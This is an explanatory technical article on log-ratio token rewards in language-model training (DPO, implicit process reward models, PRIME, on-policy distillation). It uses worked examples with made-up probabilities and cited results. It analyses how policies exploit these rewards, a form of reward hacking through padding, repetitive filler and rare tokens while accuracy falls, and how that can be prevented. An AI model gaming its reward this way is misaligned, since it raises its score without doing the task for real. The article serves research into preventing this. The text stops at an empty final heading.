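# How language models exploit log-ratio token rewards, and whether updating the reward model online prevents it

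## What a log-ratio token reward is and how a model is trained on it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. To calculate a log-ratio token reward, researchers divide the probability that one model gives a token by the probability that another model gives the same token, then take the logarithm of the result. They use these rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts its probabilities towards the outputs that scored well.

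A shop packs pens in boxes of twelve. How many pens are in seven boxes? One response to this maths problem is "So 7 × 12 = 84". Two models score it. One has had extra training on solutions marked correct or incorrect, and the other is the same model before that training. The scores below use made-up probabilities.

| Token | Probability after the extra training | Probability before it | Logarithm of the ratio |
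|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| × | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| = | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 84 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The whole response scores 0.81 (the entries are rounded). Had it ended in "74", to which the two models give 0.02 and 0.10, the last token would have scored −1.61. Nobody graded the tokens one by one. In symbols, the reward for the token $y_t$ at position $t$ is

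$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the text before that token, prompt included, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The model $\pi_\phi$ in the numerator is the implicit reward model. It is "implicit" because its rewards come straight from its token probabilities, whereas an explicit reward model has an added output head that produces a score. The model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator is the reference model, usually the one from which training started. The language model that learns from these rewards is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, and is usually a third model.

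### Return, baseline and advantage

Reinforcement learning treats writing a response as a sequence of decisions. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The reward is zero for every token except the last, whose reward often comes from an outcome verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. A log-ratio reward instead gives every token its own score.

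The return of a token is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the response. If a verifier gives a single reward of 1 at the end, every token has a return of 1. With the scores in the table and $\beta = 1$, "So" has a return of 0.81 and "84" has a return of 0.41.

A return means little until one knows what was to be expected. A correct answer to an easy problem carries less news than a correct answer to a hard one. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, $b$, and call the difference the advantage. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, write it as

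$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r(y_s) - b$$

where $T$ is the last position and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ the sum is the plain return. One common baseline uses several rollouts, complete responses sampled from the policy, for the same prompt, and subtracts from each rollout's reward the average reward of the others. Suppose three rollouts out of four are correct. Each correct one then has an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the wrong one has 0 − 1 = −1. *ARCA* (2026) gives the reason for the subtraction: it makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on the token sampled at that position.

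The policy then moves its weights along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

Training makes a token with a positive advantage more probable in that context and a token with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The value of a state, $V(s_t)$, is a finer baseline than a group average. It is the expected return given the text written so far.

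### From ranked pairs to token scores

The log-ratio entered the field through a method meant to avoid reinforcement learning. Before it, developers who wanted a model to follow human preferences trained a reward model on pairs of responses that people had ranked, and then trained a policy to maximise that reward minus a penalty. The penalty was $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), began from a known formula for the best possible policy under that objective, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$:

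$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So a reward function is a log-ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, but it cancels as soon as one compares two responses to the same prompt. The DPO loss makes that comparison, using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

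$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the log-ratio of a whole response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss trains a reward model and a policy at once, because they are the same network.

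DPO treats a whole response as one action. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, however, so its log-ratio is a sum of token log-ratios, and one can ask whether the separate terms mean anything. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation with tokens as the actions. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ they obtained

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

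where $V^*$ is the value under that policy with the KL penalty counted in. The right-hand side is an advantage: the token's own reward plus the change in prospects that the token brings about. They also proved that every per-token reward has a log-ratio counterpart with the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences, as long as people compare full responses to the same prompt.

These statements are about an optimum, and how close a trained model gets to it depends on its data. As a check, the same paper planted two errors in a summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. In a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters, the token rewards changed at both errors and barely anywhere else. The paper calls this evidence qualitative, and it consists of a few worked examples with no error rate.

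Ranked pairs are awkward for mathematics, where a checker simply marks each response right or wrong. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, kept the log-ratio and changed the loss. With a label $l$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and with $r(y) = \sum_t r(y_t)$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\, l \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r(y))\big)\big]$$

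They set $\beta$ to 0.05 and trained on about 33,000 maths problems, each with eight responses sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked against the known answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps or tokens of a response. They called their model an implicit PRM because it scores tokens even though its training labels cover only whole responses.

Their licence for reading the scores this way is a proposition about partial sums. Add up the token rewards as far as position $t$, and the total equals

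$$\beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\leq t})}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

which is a kind of average, weighted towards high scores, of the final reward over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. The difference between one partial sum and the next is then the contribution of one token. The identity is algebra and holds for any two language models, trained well or badly. The final reward inside it is also the implicit reward model's own score for the finished text, which may or may not agree with the verifier.

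### What the two losses leave open

The cross-entropy loss depends on the token rewards only through their total $r(y)$, and the DPO loss only through the difference between two such totals, so neither loss depends on how a total is divided among the tokens. In the pens example, a reward model could give "So" a probability of 0.45 and leave "84" at the reference model's 0.60. The total would still be 0.81 and the loss on that response would be the same, but all the reward would come from the opening word.

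Longer responses allow many more ways to distribute the same total across tokens. Suppose the reward model should give a correct 500-token response a 90 per cent chance of being correct. With $\beta = 0.05$, the token log-ratios must then add up to about 44. They do if every token is about 9 per cent more probable under the reward model than under the reference model, or if twenty tokens are nine times as probable and the other 480 are unchanged.

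*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the token scores "only weakly identified" for this reason, and warns that they may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers. There is less freedom in how to allocate the reward among tokens across a whole dataset than in one response, because the same tokens recur in right and wrong solutions and a single set of weights has to fit them all. How a trained network allocates the reward is partly an empirical question. For the errors planted in the Reddit summary, the allocation looked sensible.

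### Why anyone wants a reward at every token

Dense rewards, which are given at every token or step, are attractive because they help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response caused its success or failure. A survey by Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts responses to grade-school problems at around 500 tokens, while those of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 average about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When a verifier's verdict is the only reward, the standard methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so training on a failed solution makes its good steps less probable along with the mistake that caused the failure.

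Cui and colleagues also object that rewards given only at the end of a response can reinforce solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and that they waste samples because a long rollout yields only one number. *Text2Grad* (2025) argues that when two responses differ by the same total reward, token-level rewards give more weight to early differences in the text than an end-of-sequence reward does.

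The older way to get dense rewards is to label each step, which takes a lot of work. Yuan and colleagues consider an automatic method that estimates the worth of each step by sampling continuations from it. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, every problem needs 80 sampled solutions. They found that this method took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy implicit PRM. Log-ratio rewards need only the right-or-wrong labels that a verifier already produces.

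The case for dense rewards is unsettled. Zhang grants that giving every token equal credit, though crude, works for shorter responses. Cui and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the leading models of the time relied mainly on outcome rewards and had shown no meaningful progress with dense ones. They also point out that the correctness of a single step can be ambiguous, because a wrong step sometimes helps by ruling out an approach.

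### Frozen, updated and borrowed reward models

Researchers use log-ratio rewards in training in three ways. One is with a frozen reward model, where they train $\pi_\phi$ once, on responses collected beforehand, and keep its weights fixed while the policy trains. As the policy changes, its text becomes less like the text the reward model was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Cui and colleagues argue that, because of this shift, optimising against a static reward model eventually leads to reward hacking.

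PRIME (Process Reinforcement through IMplicit rEwards) updates its reward model online. The outcome verifier marks each new batch of rollouts, and the reward model trains on the marked batch while the policy trains too. The reward model is an implicit process reward model (PRM), which can learn from the verifier's marks without any step labels. On-policy distillation does not train a reward model. A fixed teacher, typically a stronger language model, supplies the numerator of the ratio, and the student being trained supplies the denominator and the rollouts.

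### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the policy raises its reward without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure. Detecting it requires measuring both the reward and an independent check, such as the share of correct answers. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows the typical pattern for an explicit process reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts. The process reward on validation data rose throughout the run, while the success rate peaked and then fell.

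The same divergence can appear with log-ratios. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to turn questions into SQL database queries and tracked the implicit reward that a DPO model gave to its own outputs. When the training data contained only bare queries, accuracy peaked and then dropped while the implicit reward kept rising. The average query grew from 173 to 219 characters, and the share that would not run rose from 2.0 to 19.6 per cent. In one failed query, the token with the highest reward was wrong and appeared nowhere in the training data. Because DPO does not use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to collect the reward, the experiment shows only that a log-ratio score can rise while accuracy falls.

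Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment with worked reasoning added to the training data. Reward and accuracy then rose and levelled off together, query length hardly changed, and fewer queries failed to run. This is ordinary learning, where a rising reward reflects a real gain. A change of style during training, such as longer responses, therefore does not by itself prove exploitation, because longer reasoning can produce more correct answers.

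Training instability is a separate problem from reward exploitation. In an unstable run, the updates are too noisy or too large, and the reward swings or collapses, often along with accuracy. PRIME computes the returns from token rewards and from the verifier separately because mixing the raw values can cause numerical problems. If a policy fails to raise its reward, it is not exploiting it, however poor its text becomes. The two problems can look alike on a plot of accuracy alone, so the reward must be plotted too.

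These definitions raise two questions. The first is whether a policy rewarded with the log-ratio of two models' token probabilities learns to write better answers, or learns to produce longer text, repetition, favoured wordings and tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. The second is whether the reward model must be retrained during the run to prevent exploitation, or whether a frozen one is enough.

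## What the mathematics says a policy will be pushed towards

A log-ratio reward is a formula, so we can work out which kinds of text it favours before running any experiment. Some of these results are published, and the others follow from the definitions in a few lines of algebra. They all concern averages and optima, so they show the direction in which training pushes a policy. How far the policy moves in a real run depends on sampling, the learning rate and the number of steps.

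### Extra tokens cost at first and pay later

Suppose only three tokens, A, B and C, are possible at some position in a response, and the two models give them these probabilities.

| Token | Reference model | Reward model | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3999 | 0.199 | −0.70 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.30 |

Take $\beta = 1$ and a policy that still writes exactly like the reference model. Its average reward at this position is 0.60 × 0.29 − 0.3999 × 0.70 + 0.0001 × 2.30, or about −0.11. The minus sign is no accident of the numbers. Rafailov and colleagues give the general identity:

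$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. Text sampled from the reference model therefore receives a negative reward on average, whatever the reward model has learned. Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to explain why the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during DPO training while the gap between them grew. They saw this when they fine-tuned the model on summaries before DPO, but without that step the average reward showed little trend.

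The same algebra, with the tokens sampled from the reward model instead, gives $+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example that is +0.09. For any other policy, one can split the log-ratio into $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_\phi)$ and take the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi)\big]$$

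The average reward turns positive once the policy is further from the reference model than from the reward model. If the policy in the example moves in a straight line from the reference model to the reward model, the average reward crosses zero a little after the halfway point.

This matters for response length because a hundred extra positions like this one lower the total reward by about 11 at the start of training and raise it by about 9 once the policy resembles the reward model. Maximising the total therefore favours stopping early at first and writing more later, regardless of the quality of the answer. Both pressures require a reward model that already differs from the reference model. In PRIME, Cui and colleagues start the reward model as a copy of the reference model, so every token reward is initially zero and the pressures can develop only as the reward model trains.

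A policy can also get more reward than the average. Each model's token probabilities add up to one, so wherever the two models differ, at least one token has a positive log-ratio. Unless that token is the end-of-response token, the policy can choose it and continue generating. With no discount and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the token rewards themselves provide little incentive to end the response.

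### Tokens that the reference model finds unlikely

Token C's reward is eight times token A's, although the reward model gives C a probability of only 0.001. This is because the reward depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, not on how large those probabilities are. Since $\pi_\phi$ cannot exceed 1, no token's reward can exceed $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a single token can receive a large reward only if the reference model gives it a low probability. With $\beta = 1$, the maximum reward is 0.01 for a token with a reference probability of 0.99 and 9.2 for one with a reference probability of 0.0001.

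A similar rule applies to whole responses. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is exactly 1, because the average is the sum of the reward model's probabilities. By Markov's inequality, at most one in $k$ of those responses can have a ratio of $k$ or more. The token log-ratios of the correct 500-token response in the previous section had to add up to about 44, and fewer than one in $10^{19}$ of the reference model's responses can score that high. A reward model can give such scores to particular texts, such as those it trained on, but not to any noticeable share of what the reference model writes. To get very high scores, a policy therefore has to produce text that the reference model rarely writes. Such text isn't necessarily bad, since a correct solution to a hard problem may also be rare.

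How far it goes depends on the penalty for leaving. Suppose the policy maximises the log-ratio reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta'$, which need not equal the $\beta$ that scales the reward. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from which DPO began, then gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, derive the same optimum for on-policy distillation and write $\lambda$ for the exponent $\beta/\beta'$. Applied to the three tokens as if each were a complete response, it gives these probabilities in per cent:

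| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 60.0 | 40.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 (reward model) | 80.0 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 90.7 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 90.5 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 64.9 | 0.8 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 0.1 | 79.7 |

When the penalty has the same strength as the reward, the best policy is the reward model itself. Up to a point, weakening the penalty moves probability from B to A, as a developer would want. Weakening it further moves most of the probability to C, which has about 80 per cent at $\beta' = \beta/5$ and all of it when there is no penalty. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that maximising reward alone has a deterministic optimum, whereas the KL term keeps the best policy random. Cui and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0 in all their PRIME experiments. They do limit how far each update can move the policy, but this does not change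 the optimum.

The weight of a token in the formula also equals $\pi_\phi$ times the ratio to the power $\lambda - 1$, so when $\lambda$ is modest, the danger depends heavily on extreme ratios. At $\lambda = 1.5$, token C would still have only 0.3 per cent. For a token with a probability of 0.001 under the reward model to reach about 23 per cent, its ratio would have to be 100,000 instead of 10. Yang and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1.25$ beat ordinary distillation and that 1.5 could make training unstable. They attribute the instability to training that pushes students towards tokens whose log-ratios are far too large because of bias.

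Such biased ratios are hard to catch when fitting a reward model. Suppose C's true log-ratio were 0 and the 2.30 were pure error. Weighted by the reward model's own probabilities, that error would add only 0.001 × 2.30², or about 0.005, to the mean squared error, which is too little to notice. Yet it would be the only reason C gets 80 per cent at $\lambda = 5$. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, show more generally that a target pushed beyond the teacher by a fixed coefficient can put substantial probability on tokens the teacher rarely predicts, even when the error in the scores is small on average under the teacher. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that overrated rare tokens may encourage repetitive or prolonged reasoning.

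#### A weak penalty also favours length

For responses longer than one token, the optimum applies to the probabilities of whole responses. To get the policy's next-token probabilities from it, one has to multiply each token's weight by a factor for everything that could follow:

$$Z_\lambda(y_{\leq t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\phi(\text{rest} \mid y_{\leq t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest} \mid y_{\leq t})}\right)^{\lambda}\,\right]$$

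The factor is always 1 when $\lambda = 1$. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least 1 when $\lambda > 1$ and at most 1 when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Nothing follows the marker that ends the response, so its factor is always 1. A penalty weaker than $\beta$ ($\lambda > 1$) therefore tilts the best policy towards tokens that continue the response, and a stronger penalty tilts it towards stopping. The tilt is small at each position, but the factors multiply across positions. At $\lambda = 1.25$, one position like the one with A, B and C contributes a factor of about 1.03, and a hundred of them contribute about 17.

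Yang and colleagues saw responses lengthen as $\lambda$ rose above 1, and they suggest that the implicit reward has a length bias. The factor $Z_\lambda$ is unlikely to be the direct cause in their runs, because the update for each token depends only on that token's log-ratio and not on what follows.

#### Why a run may never find the token

A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns only from tokens that it samples. A policy that starts from the reference model samples C once in 10,000 visits to this position. With no penalty, the average push on a token's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) is the token's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the start, this push is +0.24 for A, −0.24 for B and +0.0002 for C. The run first moves probability from B to A, and it may end long before C matters. Fang and colleagues point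 out the same weakness in ordinary on-policy distillation, where the gradient vanishes for tokens that the student rarely produces. They consider this a fault because the student should sometimes learn those tokens. When the reward has errors in the tail, the small gradient also slows the policy from learning to exploit them.

A one-in-10,000 chance of sampling a token like C is a weaker brake than it seems. Cui and colleagues sample four responses to each of 256 prompts at every step. If each response had 500 tokens and each position had one token like C, a batch would contain about 51 of them. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so rewarding an odd token in one context can make it, or tokens like it, more probable in others.

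#### Earlier and later remedies

The same defect appeared in text generation before anyone trained on these rewards at scale. Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires no training and picks the text that maximises the log-ratio between a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" one. This rule alone can select absurd tokens that have a low probability under the expert and an even lower one under the amateur. Li and colleagues therefore allowed a token only if its probability under the expert was at least some fraction, such as a tenth, of that of the expert's most probable token. In the example, a tenth would set the threshold at 0.08, which excludes C and keeps B, and A would then have the highest log-ratio.

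Fang and colleagues use a newer version of the idea in distillation. They build the student's target only from the tokens that the teacher ranks highest, and keep the target within a KL distance $\epsilon$ of the teacher at every position. They prove that the target can then give a set of tokens with total teacher probability $\rho$ a probability of at most $(\epsilon + \log 2)/\log(1/\rho)$. For C, which has a teacher probability of 0.001, this bound is 11 per cent when $\epsilon = 0.1$. The bound is loose, and the exact limit is about 4 per cent, but both are far below 80 per cent. Log-ratio training with a frozen reward model and no penalty has no such limit.

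### Why paying every token does not change the destination

The calculations so far have moved between single tokens and whole responses. Whether that is legitimate depends on how the trainer adds up the rewards. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the return of the token at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r(y_s) = r(y) - \sum_{s<t} r(y_s)$$

that is, the score of the whole response minus what the earlier tokens have already earned. The policy has written those tokens before it samples $y_t$, so the subtracted sum cannot depend on which token it picks. The sum is a baseline, and a baseline of this kind leaves the average update as it was. On average, then, the policy moves exactly as it would if it received $r(y)$ in one payment at the end.

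*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the same cancellation for an explicit reward model. It scores every prefix of a response and rewards each token with the change in score it brings. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, leaving the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. The prompt's score does not depend on the response, so the best policy stays the same. The paper also reaches this conclusion through potential-based shaping, an older reinforcement learning result that adding the change in some function of the current state to each reward does not alter the optimal policy.

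Dense rewards do make the policy's updates less noisy. If every token received the whole score, the "84" in the pens example would get credit for the reward of the opening "So", which it could not have influenced. Subtracting the reward already received before each token removes that credit, and less noisy updates can mean that training needs fewer samples. Dense rewards cannot fix a bad score, however. If $r(y)$ is highest for overlong or odd responses, a policy rewarded token by token will also move towards them, perhaps sooner.

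The argument holds only if returns are undiscounted and the baseline does not depend on the token. In practice, trainers often drop one of these conditions.

**Discounting.** When $\gamma$ is below 1, the terms no longer add up to the whole score, so the division of credit among tokens starts to matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 500 tokens later counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. In the pens example, "So" and "84" each earned 0.41. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return of "So" is 0.64. If the reward model had put the entire 0.81 on "So", its return would be 0.81, although the response as a whole would score the same. Training would then reinforce the opening word more strongly for reasons unrelated to the answer.

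**Immediate rewards only.** Yang and colleagues note that current work on distillation sets $\gamma$ to 0, so each token's update depends only on its own log-ratio. A token that earns little but leads to a good solution gets no credit for the solution. This would be harmless if the log-ratio already included the token's effect on what follows. For an optimal policy it does, as the formula in *From r to Q* shows, because the log-ratio there includes the change in expected future reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantage function of any policy, good or bad, can serve as a per-step reward when full returns are used, and that maximising its sum leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. It also shows that using the expected return as a reward, with no baseline subtracted, can lead to a worse policy. Neither result establishes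 that a trained network's log-ratios are accurate advantages, and training with $\gamma = 0$ relies on their being accurate.

**A baseline at every token.** PRIME subtracts its baseline from each token reward before it adds them up. Leaving out the verifier's part, Cui and colleagues write the advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ as

$$\sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{\,s-t}\left[r_\phi(y^i_s) - b\right], \qquad b = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_\phi(y^j)$$

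where $K$ is the number of rollouts for the prompt. At $\gamma = 1$ the baseline contributes $-b$ times the number of tokens still to come. That number depends on the token just chosen, since some tokens end a response and others open a new paragraph. So $b$ no longer acts as a neutral baseline, and the policy climbs $r_\phi(y) - b\,|y|$, the whole score minus a charge for length. A negative $b$ turns the charge into a bonus.

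The amount PRIME subtracts from each token depends on how one reads the definition of $b$. The formula adds up the scores of whole responses, but the accompanying text refers to "averaged implicit process rewards", and for another algorithm, GRPO, the first version of the paper divides each response's score by its length before averaging. A per-token average seems more likely, because otherwise PRIME would subtract a whole response's score from every token.

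Subtracting a per-token average $b$ leaves a typical token's reward close to zero, so the pressures towards short text early in training and long text later largely cancel. Tokens that score above the average are still rewarded, and when $b$ is negative these include predictable filler. Language models predict the next word of a repeated phrase with near certainty, so both models give it almost the same probability and its log-ratio is close to 0, which is above the average. With the average of −0.11 from the example and $\beta = 0.05$, a hundred tokens of such filler would add about 0.53 to the advantage of the tokens before them. By comparison, the verifier gives a correct response an advantage of 0.33 when three rollouts in four are correct. When $b$ is positive, the same filler is penalised. Since $b$ changes as the reward model trains, only measurement can show whether a PRIME run ever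 rewards filler.

### Why the split of credit is weakly determined

If the trainer uses full returns, errors in individual token rewards do little harm as long as they cancel in the total. With a discount, or with immediate rewards only, these errors affect the policy directly. It therefore matters how well training on totals determines the individual token rewards. Jia and colleagues point out that a small error in the sum is compatible with two large errors of opposite sign.

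Knowing the exact total $r(y)$ for every possible response would determine every log-ratio token reward. The totals would give $\pi_\phi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for every response, and those probabilities fix the probability of each token after each prefix. In practice, the token rewards are not fully determined, because the data cover a tiny share of the possible responses and label them only as right or wrong.

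Training on pairs of responses that share a beginning but differ in outcome would remove it, as the pens example shows. If the reward model puts the whole 0.81 on "So", the response that begins the same way but ends in "74" also scores 0.81. If the training data include that response, labelled "incorrect", the loss penalises that score. Under the sensible split, the wrong response scores −1.20. Such pairs therefore train the reward model to place the credit after the point where the two responses diverge.

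Long responses rarely provide such pairs. Yuan and colleagues trained on eight responses per problem, and eight solutions of several hundred tokens will usually diverge within the first sentence or two. After that, each prefix occurs only once in the data, so the loss on that problem can't determine which of the remaining tokens deserved the credit. Only what the network generalizes from other problems can determine that.

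Jia and colleagues' main theorem does not rule this problem out, because it concerns a policy's expected total reward and, even where it applies, does not guarantee that each step has the right reward. They prove that learning from totals needs more data than learning from step-by-step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The proof relies on states that many trajectories pass through. If the rewards before such a state were badly wrong, and the rewards after it were wrong in the opposite direction, the errors could not cancel for every combination of a beginning and an ending, so they would show up in the totals.

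The theorem also assumes good coverage, meaning that each state and action appears in the data almost as often as it will under the new policy. Many paths through a maze cross the same square, but a language model's state is the entire text so far, so two responses that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the token level their condition essentially becomes coverage of whole responses, which is hard to achieve. If a new policy makes each token of a 500-token response 9 per cent more probable than the old one did, the whole response becomes more than $10^{18}$ times as probable, and the amount of data the theorem requires grows in proportion to the largest such ratio. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance for language models, and some later methods add a training signal for the value of each prefix.

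### When the reward model is a teacher

Yang and colleagues show that on-policy distillation, with a teacher $\pi_T$ in the numerator, is the case $\beta' = \beta$ in disguise. Take the log-ratio of teacher to reference as the reward, subtract a KL penalty of equal weight, and the reference model drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

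Both terms on the left contain the average of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, with opposite signs, so these averages cancel. Maximising the left side therefore means minimising the divergence of the student from the teacher, whichever model is the reference. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the student equals the teacher.

In this setting the student has no incentive to overuse rare tokens, because its own probability is now in the denominator. If the reward model in the example is the teacher and the student starts as the reference model, the reward for token C is 2.30 at first. It shrinks as the student's probability of writing C rises, reaching zero at the teacher's probability of 0.001 and −2.30 if the student overshoots to 0.01. With a frozen reference model in the denominator, the reward for C stays at 2.30 however often the policy writes it.

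The protection is complete only at equal weights. Yang and colleagues rewrite the objective for other values of $\lambda$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[(\lambda - 1)\log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

so a student with $\lambda > 1$ does ordinary distillation plus a bonus with a fixed denominator, and the choice of reference model matters again. The bonus also adds noise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, calculate the variance of the per-token advantage and find a term proportional to $(\lambda - 1)^2$ that does not vanish as the student approaches the teacher. For the three tokens, with the student equal to the teacher, the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.1 at $\lambda = 1.25$ and of 1.6 at $\lambda = 5$.

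At $\lambda = 1$, a student that fully optimizes its objective repeats itself, pads its output and stops too early exactly as often as its teacher. But experimenters have seen students collapse into repetition or stop too early in ordinary distillation from sound teachers. Something must therefore be keeping those students from reaching the optimum.

One candidate is a student too small to copy the teacher. Suppose the lowest divergence it can reach on ordinary text is 0.1 per token, which adds up to 100 over a response of 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that the teacher would start repeating a phrase in only one in a million responses but would then carry on, and that the student can predict the repeats as well as the teacher does. A student that always starts looping near the beginning adds $\log 10^6$, or about 14, to its divergence when the loop starts and almost nothing afterwards. Looping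 therefore gives a far lower total divergence, the quantity the student minimises, than writing ordinary text badly. Stopping early can also lower the total, because tokens the student does not write add nothing to it.

That incentive exists only if the updates take later tokens into account. With $\gamma = 0$, the low-penalty tokens inside a loop don't count towards the update for the token that starts it. The updates also do very little to move the student out of a loop when student and teacher both assign high probability to the next repeat, because the log-ratio is then close to zero.

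## Tests of frozen implicit reward models on fixed text

The algebra shows where a log-ratio reward could mislead a policy, but not how often trained reward models make such mistakes. The easiest way to measure this is to have a frozen reward model score finished responses that people or a checker have already judged, without training a policy on the scores. The usual metric is accuracy, the fraction of pairs of responses to the same prompt in which the model scores the better one higher. Random guessing gets 0.5.

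Yong Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward models do worse on this measure than explicit ones, especially on text unlike their training data. The result was puzzling because developers can train both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. They differ only in the last step, where an explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a long list of numbers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the gap arises because implicit reward models rely more heavily on which tokens a response contains.

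### Why raising one answer can lower its paraphrase

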